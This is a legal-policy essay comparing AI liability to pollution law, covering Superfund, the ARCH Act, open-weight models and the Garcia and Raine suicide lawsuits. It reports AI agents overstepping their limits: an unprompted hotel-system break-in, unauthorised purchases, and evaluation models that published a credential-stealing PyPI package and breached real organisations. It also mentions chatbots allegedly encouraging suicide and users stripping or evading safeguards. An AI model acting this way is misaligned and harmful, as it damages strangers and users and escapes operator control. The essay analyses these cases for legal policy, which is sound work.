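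The Ninth Circuit's *Team Enterprises v. Western Investment* (2011) shows that a seller can know a lot about a harm and still owe nothing. A dry cleaner in Modesto, California, had a machine that recovered the solvent PCE from its waste water for reuse. The machine emptied the remaining water into an open bucket. The cleaner saved the PCE that separated out, but the rest had dissolved and was invisible. The cleaner poured the water down the drain, some of the PCE leaked into the soil, and the cleaner had to pay for the cleanup. It then sued the machine's maker, R.R. Street, for part of the cost.

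The cleaner argued that the machine's design left it no practical choice but to pour the water down the drain, that the manual told users to collect the water in a bucket, and that Street had never warned it about contamination. An internal memo showed that Street knew many dry cleaners poured this water away. Street still won, because the judges presumed that firms sell useful products for ordinary business reasons, not to get rid of waste. They gave the example of a shop that sells motor oil, which does not arrange for the oil to be dumped just by selling it. They thought Street had at most been indifferent to what happened to the water, but said a maker who fails to warn buyers of a danger might face a products liability claim instead.

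Street might have lost if it had controlled the disposal. The Ninth Circuit noted that Street did not keep ownership of the machine, did not connect it to the sewer, did not own the solvent and did not make dumping a condition of the sale. The cleaner had another possible claim under California nuisance law, which can hold a seller liable for instructing a customer to dispose of a chemical improperly. Both exceptions matter for AI because a developer may itself run the model, and the model's output may include instructions to the user.

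Household products get separate protection, because the U.S. Code does not count a consumer product in consumer use as a facility. If a can of paint thinner leaks in a garage, its manufacturer is not liable under Superfund. If the can later leaks in a landfill, the landfill is a facility, but the manufacturer did not arrange for the can's disposal there. Another clause bars Superfund claims for the cost of contamination caused by applying a registered pesticide, although people can still sue under other laws.

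Superfund is therefore a poor model for making every firm in the supply chain pay. A rule copied from the statute might not apply to an AI developer if a court regarded the developer as the seller of a useful product.

### Guns and firefighting foam

Courts make much the same distinction when no statute applies. They usually hold the blaster strictly liable, not the factory that made the dynamite. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun manufacturer, Oregon's highest court said that the danger must be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than arise from improper use. Ramakrishnan cites the decision as an example of how courts generally refuse to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous goods. The Third Restatement's commentary takes the same view of gun sales.

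Sellers often avoid negligence claims too. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that customers hold a driving licence, even though dealers can foresee that some will drive badly.

A developer that only sells access to a model is more like a dynamite factory than a company that blasts with dynamite. This is a difficulty for Weil, who asks courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite. The comparison works better for training and testing, which the developer does itself.

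Victims have had more success with products liability, the law on harm from defective products. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that this law is less strict than its reputation suggests. If a bottle explodes because of a crack that was not part of the design, the maker pays even if it took every care. For dangerous designs and missing warnings, however, most courts use tests that are close to negligence. They weigh a design's benefits against its risks, and they ask whether a maker that gave no warning acted reasonably.

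Products liability was central to the lawsuits over PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals found in some firefighting foams. Fire crews sprayed the foam at airports and military bases, and the chemicals seeped into drinking water. Water suppliers sued the manufacturers, claiming among other things that the foam was defective and that the companies had failed to warn of the danger. In June 2023, just before the first trial was due to start, 3M agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion over 13 years. DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion. A federal judge in South Carolina approved both settlements in early 2024. The companies did not admit liability, so the settlements indicate what the claims were worth to the two sides but don't establish whether the foam was legally defective. The EPA did not add the two best-known PFAS to the Superfund list until later that year.

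The fire crews' decision to spray PFAS foam did not protect its manufacturers from paying, but the crews were using the foam as intended. A gun used in a robbery is different because the robber has misused it. PFAS is therefore a better precedent for an AI model that causes harm in ordinary use than for one that a criminal uses to harm someone.

### An attack that nobody requested

AI harms fall into three broad kinds, depending on what the user decided:

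- **Unprompted attacks:** an agent harms a stranger although nobody asked it to.
- **Harmful advice:** a model advises or encourages a user, who then hurts themselves or somebody else.
- **Deliberate misuse:** a user who already intends harm uses the model as a tool.

The comparison with pollution works best for unprompted attacks. Suppose a travel agency asks an AI agent to compare hotel prices. The agent finds a weakness in a hotel's booking system, breaks in to get unpublished rates and deletes a week of reservations. The agency made a harmless request, and the hotel had no say in the agent's use. The developer is in much the same position as a firm whose tank has leaked onto a neighbour's land. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an even simpler case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

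A developer might try to blame the AI agent, as a plating shop might blame a vandal for a chemical release. But an agent is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. California has passed a law that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

The travel agency's liability is less clear. A rule modelled on Superfund might make it pay as an operator, while the ARCH Act would exempt it as a deployer. The exemption seems fair if the agency made an ordinary request and could not have predicted the break-in, but less fair if it gave the agent hacking tools and told it to get the rates by any means. The attack would then no longer really be unprompted, and a court would have to decide how much of it the agency had invited.

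Smaller incidents can involve the same behaviour without resembling pollution. In 2025 an OpenAI agent bought $31 worth of eggs with a Washington Post columnist's credit card without being told to. He was the user, not a stranger, so a refund under his contract would solve the problem more easily than a rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

### Garcia and Raine

Harmful advice does no damage until the user acts on it. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jailers who had the person in their care. The families in two well-known lawsuits therefore have to persuade courts that a chatbot company can share responsibility for a suicide.

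Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son Sewell had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations on the Character.AI app. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot presenting itself as a romantic partner, and that it urged him to come home to it in their last exchange. Her claims included strict products liability and negligence, based on the app's design and lack of warnings.

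In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She ruled that the app counted as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

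The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The ruling does not bind other courts. It helps later families mainly by showing a way past the first stage of a lawsuit, when many new kinds of claim fail.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged him to kill himself, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. According to Ramakrishnan, they further allege that chief executive Sam Altman brought the model's launch forward to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

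The Raines rely on strict products liability and negligence as well. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing their son's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's claims were still unproven when Ramakrishnan published his article in 2026.

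Neither family relies on the rule for blasting, which would fit poorly because it mainly protects outsiders who had no choice about the danger, and both boys were users. It would fit better if a deluded user attacked a parent, who is an outsider. The closest pollution parallel is the nuisance rule in the dry-cleaning case. A manufacturer that tells customers to use the drain can be liable, though it may not be if it supplies the machine and says nothing about the drain. A chatbot that urges a user towards suicide is arguably giving that kind of instruction. The parallel is imperfect because the manufacturer wrote its manual, while nobody at the AI company wrote or approved the chatbot's words.

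Other advice is much harder to condemn. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is a lawyer researching AI liability. They discuss how a model should answer questions from someone who might be depressed, and the conversation includes facts that the lawyer later uses to kill himself. The chatbot caused his death in the sense that he would not have died without it. But it did not encourage him, and he had a legitimate reason to ask. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should make the developer pay regardless of fault.

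If the law made developers pay whenever a chatbot's answer contributed to a death, it would treat the lawyer's case and the Raines' allegations alike. Courts could distinguish them by asking whether the chatbot's behaviour was defective, under either products liability or negligence.

### The coding tutor

Deliberate misuse is the kind of AI harm that least resembles a pollution release. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for all misuse would go much too far. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into computer systems, then empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model that makes sending email faster helps a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. He thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable just for releasing the model.

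The developer of an AI tutor should surely not be liable when a student uses its lessons to steal. The lessons were harmless until the student decided to steal, and thousands of other students may have used them to get jobs. Superfund's useful-product rule and the gun cases both support this conclusion. They give much less support to a developer whose model plans an attack on a water company and writes the code for it, because the model has then done most of the criminal's work.

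Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications of AI, not to the general models they are built on. Ramakrishnan says the idea that developers should owe nothing for misuse is indefensible, but he does not settle how much they should owe. He tentatively suggests that judges should often dismiss misuse claims early, for instance by ruling that the developer had no duty to the victim.

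One of his reasons for caution is that a general-purpose model can be misused in an enormous number of ways. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can list most of the ways it might go wrong, but nobody can do this for a model that writes code, gives legal advice and plans holidays. This also makes the risk harder to insure. This reason is weaker for the most serious misuses, which developers have already identified. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with developing weapons.

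### A careless university

Someone other than the developer may also change the model before it does harm. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. He argues that if developers were liable for carelessness they had no reason to expect, they might stop supplying models to hospitals and universities that would use them well.

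In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold manufacturers of pumps and valves liable for harm from asbestos in parts that other companies had made. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the hidden dangers of every product that someone might combine with its own.

Sharkey draws a conclusion less favorable to developers from a similar case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The Supreme Court held that companies that supplied ship equipment without asbestos parts could have a duty to warn sailors about asbestos parts added later. She suggests that the developer of an image generator might likewise have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the generator on child sexual abuse material.

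*DeVries* is a weaker precedent for AI than this suggests, because it was decided under maritime law and imposed a duty only when the equipment required the dangerous part. An image generator works without anyone's abuse images, unlike a turbine that can't run without insulation. Even so, Sharkey's result seems reasonable, because a developer that knows about the abuse can do something about it. Her argument depends on what the developer knew, so it would not make the developer pay for the university's unexpected mistake.

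### A seller that is present at every use

AI developers often have more control over how their product is used than the sellers in the gun and chemical cases had after a sale. Once Street had sold its machine, it had no legal authority to stop the cleaner from emptying the bucket down the drain. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, produces every answer on servers that it controls. Ramakrishnan describes how the developer can watch for suspicious requests, ask users to prove their age or profession, suspend an account, refer a distressed user to a crisis service and correct the model after a flaw appears.

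Street won partly because it no longer owned the machine and had no control over how the cleaner disposed of the water. A developer that hosts its own model still owns and runs it. In this respect, the developer is less like a seller of solvent than like the operator of a waste site, who can refuse what customers choose to send. Superfund makes that operator liable without proof of fault. This comparison is probably the best answer that supporters of strict liability have to the gun cases.

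But a developer can be present and still be unable to tell what a user intends. In a hypothetical case, a developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from people planning a crime. Its filter catches 90 per cent of those and blocks one innocent request in 1,000. It therefore stops 900 criminal requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, or roughly 111 innocent requests for each criminal one. A stricter filter would catch more criminals but also block more of the students, doctors and programmers whose work creates externalised benefits. Determined users also get past filters. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

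Bars are in a similar position, since their staff serve every drink and can refuse to. Many American states let the victim of a drunk driver sue the bar that served the driver, but usually only if the driver was visibly drunk or under age when served. Because the bar can refuse service, it has a duty to pay attention, but it isn't responsible for every customer who later crashes.

The same approach would suit most harmful advice. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI's system flagged hundreds of messages and the company did nothing effective, the case for liability is strong and doesn't require strict liability. Ramakrishnan would allow liability when a developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress, although he thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims. Sharkey also argues that a developer's duties continue after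 release, so the developer can't test a model once and then ignore risks that emerge in use.

The developer's control is a stronger reason for strict liability when an AI agent carries out the attack itself. The coding tutor's developer could monitor the lessons but not the theft, which might have happened months later on the student's own computer. When an agent breaks into the hotel's booking system, each step passes through the developer's servers, so the developer has repeated chances to stop the attack and can do so without denying anyone a useful answer.

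However, a rule based on control would inadvertently give developers another reason to publish a model's weights, because publishing them gives up the power to refuse requests as well as making harm harder to trace.

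## Copied model weights and the limits of a site

A leaking solvent tank can release only what is in it. As the solvent spreads, it thins out in the groundwater, evaporates or breaks down. Some chemicals last for decades, but none of them multiplies. A Superfund site extends to wherever the substance has "come to be located", so solvent that drifts under a neighbour's field brings the field into the site. Investigators can find the edge of even a very large site by drilling wells further out until the samples are clean.

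A model's weights can be copied and taken beyond the site where they are kept. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would be a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Every copy works as well as the original, and whoever makes a copy still has the original.

If a contractor removes 990 of the 1,000 drums of solvent in a dump, the remaining ten can pollute only about 1 per cent as much water. But if 1,000 people have copies of a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, and police delete 990 of the copies, each of the ten people who still have one can do everything the model allowed before. Any of them can also soon replace the deleted copies.

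Deleting copies can still help when the danger comes from many people each doing a little damage. If the 1,000 people were running small frauds, cutting their number to ten would stop most of the fraud until the copies spread again. Deletion helps much less when one person can cause a disaster. A large model also needs expensive computers to run, which limits how many copies can run at once, though not how many exist.

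Copied model weights do not decay, but some of the danger they pose can fade. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to hackers as companies repair those flaws. Instructions for making a virus would stay dangerous for much longer.

### Published, stolen or imitated

Publishing model weights is a deliberate act, so it resembles selling a product more than leaking a pollutant. But if a solvent maker stops selling solvent, its customers will eventually use up what they have, whereas a developer that takes down its download page cannot recall the existing copies. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

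Stealing model weights is closer to vandals opening a tank of acid at night. But the ARCH Act does not mention theft, and it would not give even a careful developer a third-party defence.

A model can also spread through other models derived from it. Someone who fine-tunes published weights produces a new model that is still largely the first developer's work. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. This transfers some of the first model's ability even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. Pollution seems to have no equivalent, since studying leaked solvent does not produce more of it.

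The Future of Life Institute includes distillation in the ARCH Act's "chain of development". A developer could therefore be liable for a catastrophe caused by a rival's imitation of its model, even if the rival broke the developer's terms of use, unless a court found the developer's contribution too remote. This seems harsh if the rival worked in secret, but more reasonable if the developer saw one customer asking millions of systematic questions and did nothing.

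### How long a capability stays scarce

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into an index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

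The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggested that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months.

The lag matters for liability because a developer adds only the harm that would not have happened without its release. Roughly,

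added harm = harm per month × months until an equivalent model is available

Suppose a developer publishes a model that hackers use to do $10 million of damage a month, or $600 million over five years. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the first release added only $60 million of that damage. If an equivalent model was already available, the release added almost nothing.

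The equivalent has to be a model the hackers could have used. A more capable hosted model does not count if its developer would have refused their requests. A developer that publishes weights as capable as the best hosted models may therefore give hackers a head start of several months, while one that publishes weights no better than those of existing open-weight models gives them little advantage.

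Letting developers rely on this argument creates two difficulties. The first release may speed up the second, because rivals can study it or build on it. And two developers that publish equivalent models on the same day could each cite the other's release as an excuse. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. They generally hold a person who negligently set one of the fires liable despite the other. The same rule for AI would stop developers from using each other's releases as an excuse, but it could also make a developer pay in full for harm that it barely increased.

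### The case for publishing weights

Copying a model spreads its benefits as easily as its dangers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A university can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect, and a small firm can build on one without worrying that the developer will raise the price or withdraw it. Researchers can also examine the model directly. The comparison that matched 21 models by their weights, for example, was possible only because developers had published those weights.

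Ramakrishnan's argument about externalised benefits applies especially well to a free model. Suppose a million people each gain $500 a year from one, and it does $50 million of harm. The benefit is ten times the harm, but the developer earns nothing from the downloads and can't raise a price to cover the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would probably not release the weights.

Developers benefit from open release, for example through a better reputation or customers for their other services. They can reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit by hosting a new model first and publishing its weights once equivalent models are available. Researchers and small firms would then wait a few months for the weights, which seems reasonable for a model with serious hacking ability but not for one that translates documents.

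### Five years of foreseeable harm

The ARCH Act's general rule makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes. For published weights, a separate clause covers "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release.

The clause may be meant either to limit the general rule or to add to it. A victim could argue that the general rule still covers unforeseeable harm in the eighth year. A court would more likely treat the clause as a limit, since otherwise it would achieve very little. (It also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never defines.)

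If the clause is a limit, a developer faces less liability for publishing its weights than for having them stolen. Suppose criminals use a model to cause a blackout six years after it leaves the developer's servers. The general rule could make the developer pay if the criminals had stolen the weights, but the developer would owe nothing under the Act if it had published them. This difference would give developers another reason to publish.

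The word "foreseeable" brings back part of the inquiry into fault. Suppose that three years after a release, someone fine-tunes the model to design a virus that kills 300 people. The victims' families would have to show that the developer could reasonably have expected this sort of harm. They would want its test results, its engineers' warnings and evidence of what other experts knew, much as they would in a negligence case. They would not have to show that publishing the model was unreasonable. The developer could argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but not that the benefits of publishing the model justified the risk.

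As with Henson's proposal, how much the families must prove depends on how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm. They will nearly always succeed if a general risk of catastrophe is enough, because the Act covers only models capable of causing one, but they will often fail if the developer had to foresee this particular use. The Act also bars developers from arguing that a model acted unexpectedly, which is hard to reconcile with a test of what they could have expected. A court might do so by applying the bar to what the model did and the foreseeability test to what people did with it.

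The Act does not explain the choice of five years. The time until equivalent models become available does not seem to justify it, because open-weight models catch up in months. In the hacking example, five years of liability covers ten times the harm that the release added.

A better justification is that insurers cannot easily cover a risk that never ends. Nuclear treaties have time limits too. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that the Paris Convention, which covers accidents in much of western Europe, generally allows ten years for property damage claims. Later changes allow thirty years for personal injury, because illness from radiation can take so long to appear. Five years is short by comparison, especially next to Superfund's retroactive liability. A terrorist's copy of a model would still work as well after six years as it did on the first day.

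Legislators could instead end liability once an equally capable open-weight model had been available for, say, a year. This would match liability more closely to the harm a release adds, but courts would have to decide which models were equivalent, and developers would benefit from one another's releases. A fixed period is cruder but much easier to apply. Five years is probably best seen as a compromise between victims and people who want open release to remain insurable.

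### Rice that should not have been there

Contaminants that reproduce are the closest precedent for copied weights. In 1998 Aventis CropScience, which Bayer later bought, began field trials of LLRice601, a rice engineered to survive the company's Liberty weedkiller. The trials ended in 2001, and the company did not ask permission to sell the rice. In January 2006 Riceland Foods, a large American cooperative, found traces of engineered DNA in the previous year's harvest.

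*Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) describes how Riceland traced the engineered material in its rice. The company first suspected fragments of engineered corn or soybeans from shared transport, and a laboratory could not identify such small amounts. Riceland collected more samples in May, and many contained Bayer's trait. Bayer then confirmed that the source was LLRice601.

The US Department of Agriculture then tested 396 samples from 57 varieties of rice. According to *USDA Concludes Genetically Engineered Rice Investigation*, the department found LLRice601 in only one commercial variety, Cheniere, and a related strain in only one other. A research station in Louisiana had grown Cheniere and LLRice601 at the same time. But after more than 8,500 hours of work, investigators still could not say how the two had mixed, and the department took no action against Bayer. The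 rice's maker could still be identified from the engineered gene.

The contamination was slight. Bragg (2020), in *Preventative v. Punitive*, puts it at six grains per 10,000 in Cheniere rice. Regulators found no danger to health and approved the rice that November. The damage came from foreign buyers, who had been taking more than half of America's long-grain rice. Japan stopped importing it, Russia banned all American rice and the European Union required tests. Exports fell by 622,972 metric tons between 2005 and 2008, according to Justice Goodson (2011) in *Bayer CropScience LP v. Schafer*, an Arkansas Supreme Court decision.

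The farmers in that case alleged strict liability and ultra-hazardous activity, but only their negligence claim went to the jury. The jury awarded them almost $6 million in compensation and $42 million in punitive damages, and the court upheld both. Bayer argued that the farmers had suffered a purely financial loss, which often can't be recovered in negligence. That argument failed in Arkansas and in the federal rice cases, according to *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*, a summary from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. The rulings could encourage victims of AI fraud, although the farmers could point to a physical contaminant.

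In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims over genetically modified rice. About 11,000 farmers had sued, according to DW (2011), and Bayer continued to deny negligence. Insurance Journal's *$750M Settlement Reached with U.S. Farmers over Genetically Modified Rice* (2011) reports that the settlement was open to everyone who had planted long-grain rice in the United States between 2006 and 2010, including growers who had not sued. Stoll Berne's *Bayer CropScience Settles LibertyLink Genetically Modified Rice Class Action Lawsuit* lists payments of up to $310 an acre for market losses.

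The settlement put limits on a loss that had spread across a market. Rice had a public price, and there was a record of who had planted it and a fixed period of years, so nobody had to trace grains to a particular farm. Greenpeace's *Rice Producers Pay for Accidental Release of Bayer's Genetically-Engineered Rice* (2010) put the industry's total cost at between $741 million and $1.29 billion. Greenpeace campaigns against engineered crops, but if its range is right, the settlement was worth at least 58 per cent of the loss.

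The rice was also easier to stop from spreading than a model would be. Rice takes a season to multiply and mostly pollinates itself. Officials could ban the two contaminated varieties, have seed tested before planting and require mills to test the harvest. Growers wanted to get rid of the engineered rice because they were losing customers over it. People who have downloaded a powerful model usually want to keep it, and they can copy it without going through a business, like a mill, that could check for it.

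The history of engineered crops offers evidence for both sides of the argument over strict liability. The rice farmers won under negligence, which suggests that negligence law can handle a contaminant that reproduces. But GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2008 report by Congress's auditors, counted six unauthorised releases into the food or feed supply since 2000. The causes ranged from cross-pollination to mislabelled bags of seed, and most of the officials and industry representatives the auditors asked expected more releases. That these releases kept happening under a permit system suggests that ordinary care does not remove the risk.

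A dispute over Syngenta's engineered corn is closer to deliberate open release, because the company chose to put the corn on the market. Farmers accused it of doing so too early and without the necessary safeguards. A federal court let them pursue negligence claims over the "manner, timing and scope" of the corn's launch, according to *Some GMO Corn Claims Dismissed*, also from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. A court could similarly ask whether a developer published its weights too soon, without condemning open release in general.

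Invasive species are a more discouraging precedent. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in the ballast water of ships from Europe, and they clog the intake pipes of power stations and waterworks. If workers removed 99 per cent of a population that doubled every year, it would recover in less than seven years. Unlike the rice, the mussels carried no gene that identified a company, so utilities could not tell which shipowner to sue. To prevent further invasions, Congress passed a law in 1990 that led to rules requiring ships to exchange their ballast water at sea before entering the lakes. A model of unknown origin on thousands of private computers would be more like the mussels than the rice.

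### When the developer is in another country

Pollution law sometimes applies to contamination that crosses a border. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit allowed a Superfund claim against a Canadian smelter whose waste had washed down the Columbia River into Washington State. The contaminated riverbed was in the United States, so the court did not regard the claim as applying American law to Canada. A claim over copied weights would have no contaminated site, so it would have to rely on the place where somebody suffered harm.

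The ARCH Act would apply to developers anywhere in the world whenever a catastrophe harmed a resident of the state or people could use the model there. But a state court would struggle to collect damages from a company with no American assets. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking on Epoch's index, is Chinese. A strict rule might therefore discourage American developers from publishing weights while hackers continued to download Chinese ones.

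Tran argues that liability tied to territory suits AI badly because training, fine-tuning, use and injury can each take place in a different country. In her example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the company, but it is unclear what the American developer would owe. The victim's prospects also depend on local courts and insurers, so two people with the same injury may be treated very differently.

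Pooled compensation would let victims claim from a common fund instead of suing a foreign developer. Tran's examples include the no-fault scheme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines that the Covax programme supplied to poorer countries. Claimants did not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless, and the scheme operated even where courts barely functioned. The Paris Convention has a layered fund, with at least €700 million from the nuclear operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's government and €300 million jointly from the member countries.

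An AI fund could pay a hospital that was attacked with a model nobody could trace. The hospital would still have to show that AI was involved, and Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. She is also wary of using public money. Governments had good reason to support vaccines, but a publicly financed AI fund might leave the public with the losses and developers with the profits. Charging developers would avoid that, though a flat charge would not make any of them more careful.

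Tran does not propose a particular design, and she expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any treaty difficult. The nuclear treaties also had gaps in their coverage. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna Conventions operated independently, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. China joined neither. An AI fund that began with a few willing countries would have to decide whether to pay their citizens for harm from models whose developers had not paid into the fund.

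## What cleanup means after an AI incident

People can repair some of the damage that AI systems do, though they cannot recall copied weights. The Superfund law is an obvious source for a definition of repair, since it mainly makes polluters pay response costs. But a cleanup that counts as finished under that law is often incomplete.

### From a bad smell to a number

Suppose a villager reports a chemical smell near an abandoned solvent yard. Under the EPA's cleanup rules (EPA, 2024), officials first check what has leaked, where it came from and whether anyone responsible is already dealing with it. If the leak threatens health, they can start a removal action, which is emergency work such as fencing the yard, taking away drums or supplying clean water. When the public fund is paying, this work normally stops after $2 million or twelve months, but officials can continue if the emergency persists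 or the work fits the long-term remedy.

Solvent that has reached the groundwater takes much longer to clean up. The fund pays for long-term work only at sites on the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the worst sites. Engineers take samples, estimate the danger to people nearby and compare possible remedies. A remedy must protect health and meet the relevant environmental standards unless EPA waives one. For each remedy that passes, EPA weighs how permanent it is, how much contamination it treats, what risks the work creates, how practical it is and what it costs. The public then has at least 30 days to comment before EPA decides.

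For chemicals that cause cancer, the cleanup goal is generally an extra lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for an exposed person. EPA starts from the stricter figure when no adequate legal standard exists. If a million people were exposed for life at the stricter level, at most about one would be expected to develop cancer because of it, compared with about 100 at the looser level.

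Suppose the village's water contains 500 micrograms of a solvent per litre, and drinking it for life carries an extra cancer risk of 1 in 1,000. Regulators usually assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so engineers would have to reduce the concentration to 50 micrograms per litre to meet the looser goal and to half a microgram to meet the stricter one. If the chemical has a federal drinking water limit, that limit often sets the cleanup goal. The limit for PCE, the dry-cleaning solvent, is 5 micrograms per litre.

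The goal is calculated because nobody could observe the result. About four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, so one extra case among 10,000 people would go unnoticed. The goal is also a little flexible. EPA guidance describes the upper end of the range as "not a discrete line" and allows a risk of around 1 in 10,000 if site conditions justify it.

### Sites that stay contaminated

Some solvents are heavier than water and sink into cracks in the bedrock, where they keep dissolving for decades. If engineers cannot get them out, EPA may waive a cleanup standard because meeting it is "technically impracticable from an engineering perspective". It can also waive a standard when meeting it at one site would use up money that other sites need more. The remedy must still protect people, so officials might ban new wells, stop the solvent from spreading and pipe in clean water. If too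 much contamination remains for people to use the land freely, officials must review the remedy at least every five years.

Official milestones can also sound more final than they are. EPA's *Superfund Cleanup Process* explains that a site reaches "construction completion" when the building work is done, even if the water isn't yet clean. A treatment plant may have to run for years after that.

Pollution and AI harm don't divide neatly into harm that can be cleaned up and harm that can't. Superfund's advantage is that an agency has to choose a cleanup goal for each site, publish it, and give reasons if it settles for less. No agency does this after an AI incident, and the right goal depends on the kind of harm.

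### Fifteen computers

Compromised computer systems are the easiest case. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

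In one test, the Mythos 5 model found a fictional company's instructions telling staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security company, where the package copied the company's credentials (such as passwords and digital keys), which the model used to get into more of its systems.

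PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, which stopped the leak but repaired none of the 15 systems. Somebody has to find out what the package did on each system, rebuild the system from a clean copy, replace any credentials the package could have read and check whether anyone has used the old ones. Cleanup could reasonably be considered complete when no malicious code is running, no stolen credential still works and three months of logs show no unexplained access. This standard is at least as clear as a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and much easier to check.

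Stolen information is harder to deal with because some of it, such as a patient's medical history, can't be replaced the way a password can. In another of the three incidents, an Anthropic model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic can at least delete any copies in its own records, which a criminal probably wouldn't do.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and said it was working with them on repairs. It did not say who was paying or mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Under a rule like Superfund's, the developer would owe all of them the cost of investigating, even if some found nothing missing. Under negligence, carelessness might not be hard to prove, since Anthropic accepts that careful checks of the internet connection could have prevented the incidents.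 But the owners might still recover nothing for a purely financial loss.

### An image that anyone can make again

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to turn a former colleague's holiday photo into a sexual image and posts it online. Cleanup starts with getting the image taken down. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms can also store a digital fingerprint of the image and block new uploads that match.

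None of this affects copies that people have saved. If 500 people downloaded the picture, any of them could post it again in five years, perhaps with changes that defeat the fingerprint. Even destroying every copy would not be enough, because the tool can make another image in seconds from the holiday photo, which is still available. Repair therefore includes changing the tool so that it blocks such requests, which the developer can do only if it still controls the tool.

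The woman in the picture can never be sure the harm is over. Her situation is most like that of a site with an impracticability waiver, where officials accept that the contamination will remain, limit people's exposure to it and keep checking. At present she probably does most of the checking herself. The law could require a developer to pay for a service that searches for the image and files removal requests. At $300 a year, ten years of searches would cost $3,000. Covering that response cost would help her, but it would not compensate her for the humiliation or for a job she lost because an employer saw the picture.

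### Warning the other 1,999

Cleanup has no endpoint for injury or death after an AI incident. The same is true under the Superfund law, which leaves those harms to toxic tort claims. If a father dies after following a chatbot's advice, the fair comparison is with a father who dies of cancer caused by a solvent. Both families can only ask a court for money, so the permanence of death does not by itself make the AI harm worse.

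An injury can still call for an emergency response. Suppose a chatbot has told 2,000 people that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, and one of them has died. If the developer hosts the model and has kept its logs, it can find the other 1,999 and warn them within hours. The warning serves the same purpose as supplying clean water to a village with contaminated wells, and is often faster. Some American states let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill. A similar rule would suit users who had followed the chatbot's advice but felt well.

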